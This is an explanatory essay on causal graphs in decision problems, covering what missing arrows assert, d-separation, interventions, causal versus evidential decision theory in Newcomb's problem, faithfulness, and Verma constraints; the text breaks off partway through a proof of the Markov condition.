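# When a Causal Graph May Leave Out an Arrow: Independence Assumptions and Logical Nodes in Decision Problems

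## What is a causal graph, and how is one used to make a decision?

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The geneticist Sewall Wright began the tradition in 1921, and economists, sociologists and psychologists later took it up. Decision theorists also use these graphs, with one variable for the choice and others for things the choice might affect.

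Every useful causal graph leaves out the arrow between some pairs of variables. Whoever draws the graph makes an assumption each time they leave one out, and we need to know what that assumption is and when it is justified. This matters most when a choice is correlated with something it does not cause, because the missing arrow can then determine which option comes out best.

### The slippery pavement

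The standard teaching example concerns a pavement. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), gives it five variables: the season (X₁), whether rain falls (X₂), whether the sprinkler is on (X₃), whether the pavement is wet (X₄) and whether it is slippery (X₅). The season takes four values and the others are simply true or false. The graph has five arrows:

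- season → rain
- season → sprinkler
- rain → wet
- sprinkler → wet
- wet → slippery

A parent of a variable is any variable with an arrow pointing into it. Rain and sprinkler are the parents of wet, and season has no parents. Season is an indirect cause of slipperiness, because it affects slipperiness only through rain or the sprinkler, and then through the wetness of the pavement. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) illustrates why the last step matters with the example that rain can make someone slip by wetting the pavement, but not if the pavement is covered.

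Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, suggests deciding whether to draw an arrow by asking which variable responds to which. Putting out a fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke leaves the fire burning, so the arrow goes from fire to smoke. Correlation could not settle the arrow's direction, because it is symmetric.

Behind the arrows stands a set of structural equations, one for each variable. An equation gives the variable's value as a function of its parents and of one further term:

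- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = f₂(X₁, U₂)
- X₃ = f₃(X₁, U₃)
- X₄ = f₄(X₂, X₃, U₄)
- X₅ = f₅(X₄, U₅)

The U's are error terms. An error term represents everything that influences a variable but does not appear in the graph, rather than a mistake in measurement. Pearl's examples for the wetness of the pavement are morning dew and a firefighting helicopter. The error terms are the only source of chance in the model, so once the five U's are fixed, the equations determine everything else.

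*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) specifies the functions for a close variant of the example, with cloud in place of season. The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, provided an error term is also true, which happens with probability 0.9. A wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.8.

The equals signs behave like assignments in a computer program. The equations y = x + b and x = y − b are algebraically equivalent, but as assignments the first computes y from x and the second computes x from y. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which applies Pearl's formalism to decision problems, relies on this distinction because arrows have a direction, which algebraic equations lack.

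### What drops out of the probabilities

Suppose someone wants the probability of one complete state of affairs, such as a dry summer day with the sprinkler running and the pavement wet and slippery. Probability theory always permits them to build it up one variable at a time, conditioning each on all the earlier ones:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) P(x₂|x₁) P(x₃|x₁, x₂) P(x₄|x₁, x₂, x₃) P(x₅|x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

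This is the chain rule. It holds for any five variables whatever, so nobody learns anything about pavements from it. The sprinkler graph yields a shorter product, in which each variable depends only on its parents:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) P(x₂|x₁) P(x₃|x₁) P(x₄|x₂, x₃) P(x₅|x₄)

The second formula is the graph's factorisation, and unlike the first, it can be false.

| Variable | The chain rule conditions on | The graph conditions on | Arrows left out |
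|---|---|---|---|
| Season | nothing | nothing | none |
| Rain | season | season | none |
| Sprinkler | season, rain | season | rain → sprinkler |
| Wet | season, rain, sprinkler | rain, sprinkler | season → wet |
| Slippery | season, rain, sprinkler, wet | wet | season → slippery, rain → slippery, sprinkler → slippery |

Five variables make ten pairs, of which five have an arrow. Each of the five missing arrows corresponds to exactly one variable dropped from the condition of a conditional probability. For instance, writing P(x₃|x₁) in place of P(x₃|x₁, x₂) means assuming that a report of rain doesn't help someone who knows the season guess whether the sprinkler is on.

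With four seasons and four true-or-false variables, there are 64 possible states, so an unrestricted distribution takes 63 numbers to specify, while the factorised one takes 17. Yudkowsky works through the probability of one state: the season is summer (25%), there is no rain given that it is summer (80%), the sprinkler is on given that it is summer (30%), the pavement is wet given that the sprinkler is on and there is no rain (99%), and the pavement is slippery given that it is wet (80%). Multiplying these gives a little under 5%.

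The equations lead to the factorisation only if the error terms are independent of one another. This condition fails, for example, if the season is deleted from the graph. As Galles and Pearl (2013) point out in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, the season's influence moves into the error terms for rain and the sprinkler, making them correlated. The shorter product, applied to the four remaining variables, would then give wrong answers.

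### Reading independence from the paths

Two variables are marginally independent if, with nothing else known, learning one gives no information about the other: P(a, b) = P(a) P(b). They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other: P(a, b|c) = P(a|c) P(b|c). The third variable is then said to screen off the first from the second.

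Either kind of independence can hold without the other, as three small patterns of arrows show. Every longer path through a graph is made up of these patterns.

In a chain such as sprinkler → wet → slippery, the two ends are normally correlated, so learning that the sprinkler is on makes a slippery pavement more likely. But the middle variable screens off the ends from each other. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) notes that once the observer knows the pavement is wet, learning about the sprinkler does not change the chance of slipperiness.

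A fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, behaves in the same way for a different reason. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated over the year because both depend on the season. If the sprinkler runs mostly in dry months, seeing it on is a reason to expect no rain. Within any one season the correlation vanishes, so here the common cause screens off rain from the sprinkler.

A collider reverses this pattern, because learning the value of the variable where two arrows meet creates a correlation between its causes. An example is rain → wet ← sprinkler. On a summer day, using Yudkowsky's figures, there is a 20% chance of rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on, and the two are independent once the season is known. Suppose also that the pavement gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains, the sprinkler runs, or both, and stays dry otherwise. If an observer finds the pavement wet, the chance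 of rain rises from 20% to about 45%, since rain is one of two possible causes. If the observer then hears the sprinkler running, the chance of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet pavement.

Evidence further downstream has a similar effect. *On the Logic of Causal Models* uses rain and a broken pipe as the two causes of a wet pavement. They are independent until someone learns that the pavement is wet, or merely that a passer-by has broken a leg on it.

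Pearl's rule for larger graphs, d-separation, puts these patterns together. A path is any sequence of arrows joined end to end, regardless of which way each one points. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if at least one of the following holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

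If Z blocks every path between two variables, the two are independent given Z, whatever the functions in the structural equations happen to be.

Two paths connect rain and sprinkler. One runs up through the season, which is a fork, and the other runs down through the wet pavement, which is a collider. When nothing is known, the upper path is open and the lower one is blocked, so the graph allows rain and sprinkler to be correlated. If Z contains only the season, both paths are blocked. If Z also contains slipperiness, the lower path opens, because slipperiness is downstream of the collider, and rain and sprinkler may be correlated again. Knowing about both the rain and the sprinkler separates season from wetness, but knowing only about the rain does not, because the path through the sprinkler stays open.

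### Seeing a wet pavement and wetting it

So far we have used the arrows only to track what an observer can infer. Decisions depend on a second use of them.

Rain and wet pavements are correlated. Yudkowsky lists three possible explanations: rain wets pavements, wet pavements cause rain, or pink rabbits from within the hollow Earth cause both. We can't tell which is right by observing the correlation alone, but we can test them by experiment. If we pour water on the pavement, no rain follows, which rules out the second explanation. If we seed the clouds until it rains, the pavement gets wet, which rules out the third.

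Pouring the water is an intervention: somebody sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes this as do(x), and represents it by deleting all the arrows into that variable. In the equations, X₄ = f₄(X₂, X₃, U₄) goes out and X₄ = wet takes its place. The other four equations stay as they were, because a bucket of water does not change how the season governs the rain. In the factorised product, one term disappears:

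P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅ | do(x₄)) = P(x₁) P(x₂|x₁) P(x₃|x₁) P(x₅|x₄)

The missing term is P(x₄|x₂, x₃), which described how rain and the sprinkler affect the pavement. It drops out because they have no effect while the bucket controls the pavement. An observer who merely sees a wet pavement must keep the term and update in the ordinary way, and so reaches different beliefs about the pavement's direct and indirect causes than someone who wet it with the bucket.

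With the summer figures, someone who looks out of the window and sees a wet pavement should put the chance of rain at about 45%, while someone who has just soaked the pavement should leave it at 20%. Both should put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 80%, because the arrow from wetness to slipperiness is intact in both cases.

The sprinkler works in the same way. An observer who finds it on may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. A person who switches it on may infer neither, because doing so deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler. That arrow began what Pearl calls a back-door path, a path between a manipulated variable and an outcome that includes an arrow into the manipulated variable. Here the path is sprinkler ← season → rain → wet → slippery. It contributes to the correlation between the sprinkler and slipperiness, but the sprinkler does not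 influence slipperiness through it.

### Two formulas for choosing

To use a causal graph to make a decision, one also needs to know how good each outcome would be. Decision theorists assign every outcome x a number, its utility u(x). They then calculate each act's expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

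The phrase "if the agent performs the act" can mean two things. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an intervention:

U(a) = Σₓ u(x) P(x | do(a))

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats it as a piece of news:

U(a) = Σₓ u(x) P(x | a)

Evidential and causal decision theory both let the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act. In the causal theory, this dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky paraphrases the evidential rule as doing whatever you would be glad to hear you had done.

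The difference does not show up in most everyday decisions. For example, a gardener on a summer day assigns a utility of 5 to running the sprinkler and −10 to a slippery pavement. With the sprinkler on, the pavement is slippery with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the expected utility is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. With it off, only rain can wet the pavement, so the probability that it is slippery falls to 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144 and the expected utility is −1.44. The gardener should therefore leave the sprinkler off.

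The gardener can use either formula here, because knowing that it is summer blocks the back-door path and so makes P(slippery | on) equal to P(slippery | do(on)). The two could differ if the gardener did not know the season and had only a record of a sprinkler whose setting depends on it. Learning that the sprinkler was off would then be some evidence of a rainy season, and therefore of a wetter pavement, while switching it off by hand would give no evidence about the season.

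### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two formulas recommend different acts, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both.

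Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent to take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. In Nozick's version, the agent has never known the predictor to be wrong about the agent's own choices. In Yudkowsky's, the agent has watched the predictor get a thousand earlier games right. By the time the agent chooses, nothing can change what is in the box.

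| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser. This accuracy is the only fact about the predictor that the EDT formula uses. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

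The CDT formula requires a causal graph as well as the record. As Yudkowsky observes, nobody can compute P(x | do(a)) without first drawing one, since the do-operator works by deleting arrows. Suppose the graph has no sequence of arrows leading from the choice to the contents of the opaque box. Then the probability that the box is full is the same number q whichever act the agent performs. Taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is.

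If the predictor instead watches the choice and then fills the box, with the same 99% reliability, the graph has an arrow from the choice to the box. Setting the choice then affects the probability of the million just as observing it does, so CDT calculates the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Nobody disputes the answer to this version. Newcomb's original problem has the same payoffs and reliability, but its graph has no arrow from the choice to the box.

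## What does a missing arrow claim, and what does a drawn one claim?

In Newcomb's original problem the choice and the contents of the opaque box are strongly correlated, yet the graph has no arrow from one to the other. This is consistent, because a missing arrow does not rule out a correlation. People often run together three claims about a pair of variables X and Y with no arrow between them, where Y is the later of the two:

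- X has no direct effect on Y, meaning no effect that bypasses the other variables in the graph.
- X and Y are independent given Y's parents, so anyone who already knows the parents learns nothing more about Y from X.
- X and Y are marginally independent, so X is no guide to Y even for someone who knows nothing else.

An analyst who leaves out the arrow asserts the first claim. The second follows if the Markov condition holds. The third follows only if that condition holds and no other open path joins X and Y.

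### Two witnesses and a coin

Someone tosses a fair coin, and two witnesses each report how it landed. Z is the outcome of the toss, X is the first witness's report, and Y is the second's. Each report matches the outcome with probability 0.9, and the witnesses' mistakes are independent of each other. The graph is the fork X ← Z → Y.

Let 1 stand for heads. If the coin lands heads, both witnesses report heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it lands tails, both wrongly report heads with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Averaging over the two cases gives:

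P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41

Each witness reports heads half the time, so if the reports were marginally independent, both would say heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual probability is 0.41, so the reports are correlated even though no arrow joins them. Hearing the first witness say heads raises the probability that the second will say it from 0.5 to 0.82.

The other two claims hold. Once we know the coin landed heads, the second witness has a 0.9 chance of reporting heads whatever the first one said. If someone bribes the first witness to report heads, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) stays at 0.5, because the bribe affects neither the coin nor the second witness.

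### What each claim depends on

Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. The pavement graph has no arrow from rain to slipperiness, because rain makes the pavement slippery only by wetting it. If we delete wetness from the graph, we have to draw an arrow from rain to slipperiness.

The Markov condition lets us infer the second claim from the first. It states that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything in the graph that it does not affect. Spohn's *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* (2001) applies the condition to the pavement example and obtains exactly the independences that shortened the chain rule earlier. When every arrow runs forward in time, as Spohn requires, we only need to check that each variable is independent, given its parents, of the other variables that precede it. Philosophers disagree about how widely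 the Markov condition holds, but most work with causal graphs assumes it.

The relevant parents are those of the later variable. Slipperiness is independent of the sprinkler given wetness, which is slipperiness's own parent. It is not independent of the sprinkler given the season, which is the sprinkler's parent, because within any season a running sprinkler still wets the pavement.

For marginal independence, every path between the two variables must contain a collider. If the sprinkler runs on the same schedule in every season, its only path to rain goes through the wet pavement, where two arrows meet, so rain and the sprinkler are marginally independent. They can be strongly correlated when the season controls the sprinkler, even though there is still no arrow between them.

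Someone who leaves out the arrow from the choice to the box in Newcomb's problem claims only that the choice does not directly influence the box's contents. The rest of the graph determines whether the choice and the contents can be correlated.

### Why the missing arrows carry the information

If all ten pairs of variables in the pavement graph are joined, each variable has every earlier one as a parent, and the factorisation reduces to the chain rule, which fits any probabilities. Someone who draws this fully connected graph makes no claim about independence, so no data on the five variables could prove them wrong.

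Anyone who draws a graph without cycles makes some causal claims, because such a graph leaves out at least one of the two possible arrows between any pair of variables. An analyst who draws season → slippery has denied that slipperiness affects the season. Such a denial can be substantive, as in Spohn's example of social status and annual income, each of which tends to raise the other. Spohn avoids the circle by giving every variable a date. A person's social status today can then depend on their income in 1998 without also being a cause of it.

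In a 2013 chapter quoted in *Causal Diagrams*, the sociologist Felix Elwert calls missing arrows "definitive claims of knowledge" and says that drawn arrows represent the analyst's ignorance. A drawn arrow allows an effect of any size, even a tiny one, while a missing arrow commits the analyst to an effect of exactly zero. *Causal Diagrams* gives the example of a graph with no arrow from low birth weight to infant mortality. The two are correlated, but anyone who accepts the graph must attribute the whole correlation to smoking and unmeasured risk factors.

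*Causal Inference Sequence Part II* compares a missing arrow to a term left out of a regression equation. Leaving out the term fixes its coefficient at zero, while including it leaves the coefficient open.

Elwert adds that drawing more arrows among the same variables never helps an analyst work out the size of an effect from data, unless the analyst also assumes something about the form of the equations. In course slides, Elwert puts this as "No exclusion, no identification!" An exclusion is a missing arrow, and an effect is identified if the graph and the observed probabilities together determine its size.

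In the witness example, suppose nobody recorded the coin, so we have only the two reports, which agree 82% of the time. The fork explains this, but the second witness might instead have never looked at the coin and repeated the first witness's report with probability 0.82. In both cases P(X=1, Y=1) is 0.41. Bribing the first witness to report 1 would leave the probability that the second reports 1 at 0.5 if the fork is right, but raise it to 0.82 if the second witness is copying. An analyst who allows both an arrow from X to Y and an unrecorded common cause cannot tell which of these answers, or which mixture of them, is right, however many pairs of reports they collect. Ruling out either the arrow or the common cause would settle the answer.

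A guarantee of independence from a missing arrow is more informative than a guarantee of dependence from a drawn one, though the latter may seem more natural. The joint probabilities of two true-or-false variables, X and Y, take three numbers to specify. Independence requires that P(X=1, Y=1) = P(X=1) P(Y=1), which leaves only two of those numbers free. Dependence excludes only the cases where this equation holds exactly, so all three remain free. *On the physics of nested Markov models* (2024) states more generally that each conditional independence reduces the dimension of the set of possible distributions.

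The savings grow quickly with the number of variables. An unrestricted distribution over 30 true-or-false variables takes more than a billion numbers to specify, while a graph in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240.

Causal inference also relies on independences. To treat the correlation between a medicine and recovery as the medicine's effect, an investigator has to know that no common cause contributes to it. If a graph recorded only dependences, the investigator could learn at best that no common cause contributes in some of the distributions the graph allows, but not whether theirs is one of them.

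### When a drawn arrow leaves no correlation

Two causal routes can cancel. Suppose X affects Z, and both of them affect Y:

Z = 2X + U_Z

Y = 3Z − 6X + U_Y

Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, which raises Y by 6. It also lowers Y by 6 through the direct arrow from X to Y, so the total effect is zero. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3U_Z + U_Y, which does not contain X. If the error terms are independent of X, then X and Y are marginally independent, even though an arrow joins them. The arrow still matters because raising X by 1 while holding Z fixed lowers Y by 6.

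Inferring a dependence from a drawn arrow therefore requires an assumption beyond the Markov condition. The weaker of the two usual candidates is minimality, the assumption that deleting any arrow from the graph would break the Markov condition. An arrow then means that the child depends on that parent given the child's other parents. In the pavement graph, as Spohn explains, minimality implies that rain depends on the season, slipperiness depends on wetness, and wetness depends on rain given the state of the sprinkler.

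Faithfulness is the stronger assumption that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. Under faithfulness, any two variables joined by an arrow are correlated even when nothing else is known.

The cancelling equations satisfy minimality because deleting any of the three arrows would imply a false independence. Deleting the arrow from X to Y, for example, would imply that X and Y are independent given Z. But the equations violate faithfulness because X and Y are marginally independent, and the graph with all three arrows does not imply that independence.

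Someone who assumed faithfulness here would draw the wrong graph. They would find that X and Y are each correlated with Z, but independent of each other until they take Z into account. A collider produces this pattern, so they would draw X → Z ← Y, leaving out a real arrow and reversing another.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a remarkable coincidence. If the coefficient were −5.9 instead of −6, X would have a total effect of 0.1 on Y. If coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous range, exact cancellation would have probability zero.

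But many systems are not random in this way. When the weather turns cold, a house loses heat and a thermostat turns up the furnace. The better the thermostat works, the weaker the correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature, even though the weather affects the house through both heat loss and the furnace. Evolution can produce similar balances in living things, and so can people deliberately trying to hold something steady. Faithfulness is least safe to assume when something adjusts one causal route to offset another.

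It can also fail without opposing effects. Suppose a bell rings whenever two fair coins match. Each coin is a cause of the ringing, but someone who sees only one coin should still put the chance that the bell rings at one half.

Even when faithfulness holds, it can be hard to use. In a linear chain whose two links each have a correlation of 0.1, the ends have a correlation of 0.01. It takes about 400 observations for a correlation of 0.1 to reach twice its standard error, and about 40,000 for a correlation of 0.01. With a few thousand observations, an analyst could easily mistake this weak dependence for independence.

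### Two graphs for one table of probabilities

A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles paired with a probability distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. Spohn, following Pearl, also requires minimality. The definition does not mention causes, so *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* separates statistical graphs, which model only the joint distribution of the variables, from causal graphs, which also model the process that generates the data.

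We can see the difference by building a network from probabilities alone. We use the version of the pavement example in which the sprinkler is on a timer, and leave out the season. Rain falls with probability 1/4 and the sprinkler runs with probability 1/7, independently. The pavement gets wet with probability 0.98 if both happen, 0.9 if it only rains, 0.8 if only the sprinkler runs, and 0.01 if neither happens. A wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.75 and a dry one with probability 0.01. These numbers determine the probabilities of all 16 possible states.

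Suppose an analyst knows the 16 probabilities but not what causes what. A standard procedure is to put the variables in some order and add them to the graph one at a time. For each new variable, the analyst finds the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier variables, and draws an arrow from each member of that set to the new variable.

If the order is rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, the result is the graph we would expect. Suppose the analyst instead starts with wetness and then adds the sprinkler, slipperiness and rain:

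1. The pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.121. Independence would give 0.32 × 0.143 = 0.046, so the sprinkler gets an arrow from wetness.
2. Slipperiness depends on wetness, and the sprinkler adds nothing once wetness is known. It gets one arrow, from wetness.
3. Rain depends on both wetness and the sprinkler. On a wet pavement the chance of rain is 97% if the sprinkler is off and 29% if it is on, so rain gets an arrow from each.

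| Order | Arrows | Numbers needed | Chance of rain if someone keeps the pavement dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery | rain → wet, sprinkler → wet, wet → slippery | 8 | 25% |
| Wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain | wet → sprinkler, wet → slippery, wet → rain, sprinkler → rain | 9 | 3.3% |

The second graph is a valid Bayesian network. It assigns the same probability as the first graph to each of the 16 states, so an observer should make the same inferences with either one. Read causally, however, the second graph is absurd, because it has wet pavements and sprinklers causing rain.

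The two graphs give different results only for interventions. Suppose someone keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin. In the first graph, this intervention deletes the arrows into wetness and leaves the chance of rain at 25%. In the second, wetness has no parents, so setting it has the same consequences as observing it, and the chance of rain falls to 3.3%.

The second graph needs an extra number, which is some reason to reject it even without a tarpaulin. Rain and the sprinkler are marginally independent in the data, but the second graph joins them by both an arrow and a fork through wetness. These two connections must cancel exactly to match the data, so the second graph violates faithfulness. If the analyst assumes faithfulness and knows there are no unrecorded common causes, the 16 probabilities are enough to determine the direction of all three arrows in the first graph.

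Faithfulness and simplicity do not always determine the direction of an arrow. In the original pavement graph, the season controls both rain and the sprinkler. Reversing the arrow from season to rain gives a graph that implies exactly the same independences and takes the same 17 numbers to fill in, so we cannot use either criterion to decide whether the season causes the rain or the rain causes the season. We could decide by seeding the clouds to make it rain, which we expect would leave the season unchanged.

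### Do the arrows add anything to the independences?

Many researchers conclude that a causal graph includes assumptions that no Bayesian network includes. On their view, a variable in a causal graph has the same probability whether someone observes its parents' values or sets them to those values, so P(x | parents) = P(x | do(parents)). This equation is an additional assumption because no table of ordinary probabilities contains the right-hand side.

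Spohn disagrees with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed one of the main theories of how to infer causes from statistics. They leave causation undefined, much as statisticians can work with probability without saying what it is, and take it as an axiom that causal graphs behave like Bayesian networks. Spohn accepts nearly all of their formal theory, but he thinks this behaviour defines causal dependence.

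He can set aside the reversed graphs because he also assumes that causes come before their effects. A variable's direct causes are the members of the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from all the other earlier ones. Each variable has exactly one such set, so once the temporal order is given, the probabilities determine every arrow. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption that causes come first is enough to rule out an arrow from the choice to the box, since the predictor fills the box before the choice is made.

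Spohn himself raises the difficulty that this definition depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the first witness reports before the second and the analyst leaves out the coin. The two reports are correlated, so by the definition the first is a direct cause of the second. When the analyst adds the coin, the arrow disappears. Everyone accepts that a finer description can turn a direct cause into an indirect one, but it is harder to accept that it can turn a cause into something that was never a cause.

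Spohn responds that the real causal dependences are those in a single network containing every variable needed to describe the world. He concedes that this network and its probabilities are "entirely ill-defined and speculative entities". He also concedes that space and time contribute something to the idea of causation, and he limits his thesis to how we can know about causes, not what they are metaphysically.

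Spohn's argument for the thesis starts from a practice of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. When a causal graph violates the Markov condition, they look for a more detailed graph that satisfies it, and Spohn thinks they always succeed, apart from some cases in quantum physics. He argues that this success would be an incredible coincidence if causation were something independent of Bayesian networks, but is to be expected if fitting into a suitably refined network is what we mean by causation.

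Spohn relies on the all-inclusive network to settle all causal questions, but Pearl argues that causation would disappear from a model of the entire universe because nobody would be left outside it to intervene. For Pearl, causal claims make sense only when somebody treats part of the world as the system and the rest as its surroundings.

The coincidence argument depends on the claim that no independent account of causation is available. Spohn considers mechanisms, energy transfer and manipulation, and finds them circular, irrelevant to the social sciences or no more basic than what they are meant to explain. Someone who thinks we understand manipulation better than screening off will not be persuaded. But neither side thinks that a list of independences alone determines the arrows. Spohn has to add the order of events in time, and Pearl what happens under interventions.

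### Common causes that nobody recorded

So far most of the graphs have included every common cause. In practice some go unrecorded, and ordinary arrows may then be unable to represent what remains. Suppose a sprinkler wets a lawn, a cleaning lorry wets the street beside it, and rain wets both:

sprinkler → lawn ← rain → street ← lorry

Suppose nobody recorded the rain. The wetness of the lawn and of the street are correlated, so the graph has to connect them. But an arrow from lawn to street would open a path from the sprinkler to the street, which are independent in the data. An arrow from street to lawn would open a path from the lorry to the lawn, which are also independent. No graph made only of ordinary arrows can match all the independences among the four remaining variables.

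Researchers deal with this by adding a double-headed arc, written lawn ↔ street. The arc stands for one or more common causes outside the graph that make the two error terms correlated. As with arrows, an analyst makes the definite claim by leaving the arc out, which asserts that the two error terms are independent. The analyst can therefore deny that one variable directly affects another without also denying that they share an unrecorded cause, or the reverse.

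With unrecorded causes, a missing arrow may also leave no independence behind. Take a trial in which a clinic reminds a random half of its patients to take a blood-pressure drug. The drug affects blood pressure, and blood pressure affects whether the patient is in good health a year later. Half of the patients are conscientious, which nobody records. Conscientious patients are more likely to take the drug, and they also look after their health in ways that do not affect their blood pressure. The graph is:

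reminder → drug → pressure → health, with drug ↔ health

Suppose that without a reminder, 60% of the conscientious patients and 20% of the others take the drug. With a reminder, the figures are 80% and 40%. Blood pressure becomes normal in 90% of those who take the drug and 10% of those who don't. Among patients with normal pressure, 90% of the conscientious and 30% of the others are in good health a year later. Among patients whose pressure is not normal, the figures are 70% and 10%.

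There is no arrow from the reminder to health. If this implied an ordinary independence, there would be some row in the first four lines of the table below where the reminder made no difference:

| What we know about the patient | Good health, no reminder | Good health, reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Took the drug | 73% | 68% |
| Normal pressure | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Took the drug, normal pressure | 75% | 70% |
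| Normal pressure, reweighted | 60% | 60% |

Among all patients, the reminder helps because it leads more of them to take the drug. Among only those who took the drug, the reminder appears to do harm. The drug variable is a collider, so patients who took the drug without a reminder are more likely to be conscientious than those who took it after one. Looking only at patients with normal pressure has a similar effect, since normal pressure is evidence that they took the drug.

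The last row comes from a different calculation. Among patients without a reminder, 40% take the drug. Those with normal pressure are in good health 75% of the time if they took it and 50% of the time if they didn't. We weight these two figures by how many patients took the drug in the whole group, rather than among those with normal pressure:

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60

For patients with a reminder, 60% take the drug and the corresponding figures are 70% and 45%:

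0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60

The two results have to agree if the graph is right. An equality of this kind is called a Verma constraint, after work by Thomas Verma and Pearl in about 1990. In the notation of *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026), it takes the form

Σ_B P(D | A, B, C) P(B | A) = g(D, C)

where A is the reminder, B the drug, C blood pressure and D health. The function g on the right does not contain A, so the reminder cannot affect the sum.

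The equality holds because 60% is the chance of good health if someone sets every patient's blood pressure to normal. That intervention deletes the arrow from the drug to blood pressure. The only remaining path from the reminder to health runs through the collider at the drug, and it is blocked as long as we don't condition on the drug. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes the general method, which is to remove the arrows into the variable and then apply d-separation to the remaining graph. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) shows that such constraints are conditional independences in a reweighted distribution, though not in the original one.

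*Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) uses a graph of this shape to contrast two missing arrows. The missing arrow from the reminder to blood pressure implies an ordinary independence between the two, given the drug. The missing arrow from the reminder to health implies only the Verma constraint. If we add an arrow from the reminder to blood pressure, every pair except the reminder and health is joined by an arrow or an arc, and no ordinary independence remains in the data, but the Verma constraint still holds.

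Researchers can use the constraint to test a graph. If the two reweighted figures had been 60% and 66% in a very large trial, at least one of the graph's assumptions would have to be wrong. The reminder might affect health in some other way, or the drug might have a side effect that bypasses blood pressure. Agreement between the figures is also informative, provided it is not a coincidence. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) excludes coincidences with an assumption similar to faithfulness, then shows that the only arc that can exist among the drug, blood pressure and health is the one between the drug and health.

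*Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* reports that ordinary independences and Verma constraints are the only equalities that such a graph imposes on the recorded data when the variables have a finite number of values. An analyst who tested only for ordinary independences in the clinic's records could not check whether the reminder and health should be joined.

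## Must every correlation be explained by an arrow or a common cause?

An analyst who leaves out an arrow denies a direct effect, but needs the Markov condition to infer an independence from that denial. The condition generalises a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956): whenever two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they have common causes that screen them off from each other. If two lamps in a room go out at the same moment, for example, we look for a blown fuse or a power cut, because both bulbs are unlikely to have failed together by chance.

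The Markov condition implies this principle as long as the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it. If X and Y are correlated, some path between them contains no collider. The arrows on such a path lead from X to Y, from Y to X, or from a common cause to both.

The Markov condition covers intermediate causes as well as common causes. For example, wetness screens off slipperiness from rain. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, notes that Reichenbach knew about both kinds of screening off but apparently never combined them into one general claim.

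### Why independent error terms are enough

Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition must hold if the graph has no cycles, each variable is a function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are jointly independent. The proof is short:

1. Because there are no cycles, we can number the variables so that every parent has a lower number than its children.
2. X₁ depends only on U₁. X₂ depends at most on X₁ and U₂, and therefore on U₁ and U₂. Continuing in this way, all the variables before Xᵢ depend only on U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁.
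3. Uᵢ is independent of all those error terms taken together, so learning the earlier variables gives no information about Uᵢ.
4. Once we know the values of Xᵢ's parents, written paᵢ, the only thing that can still make Xᵢ vary is Uᵢ. The other earlier variables therefore give no further information about Xᵢ.

In symbols:

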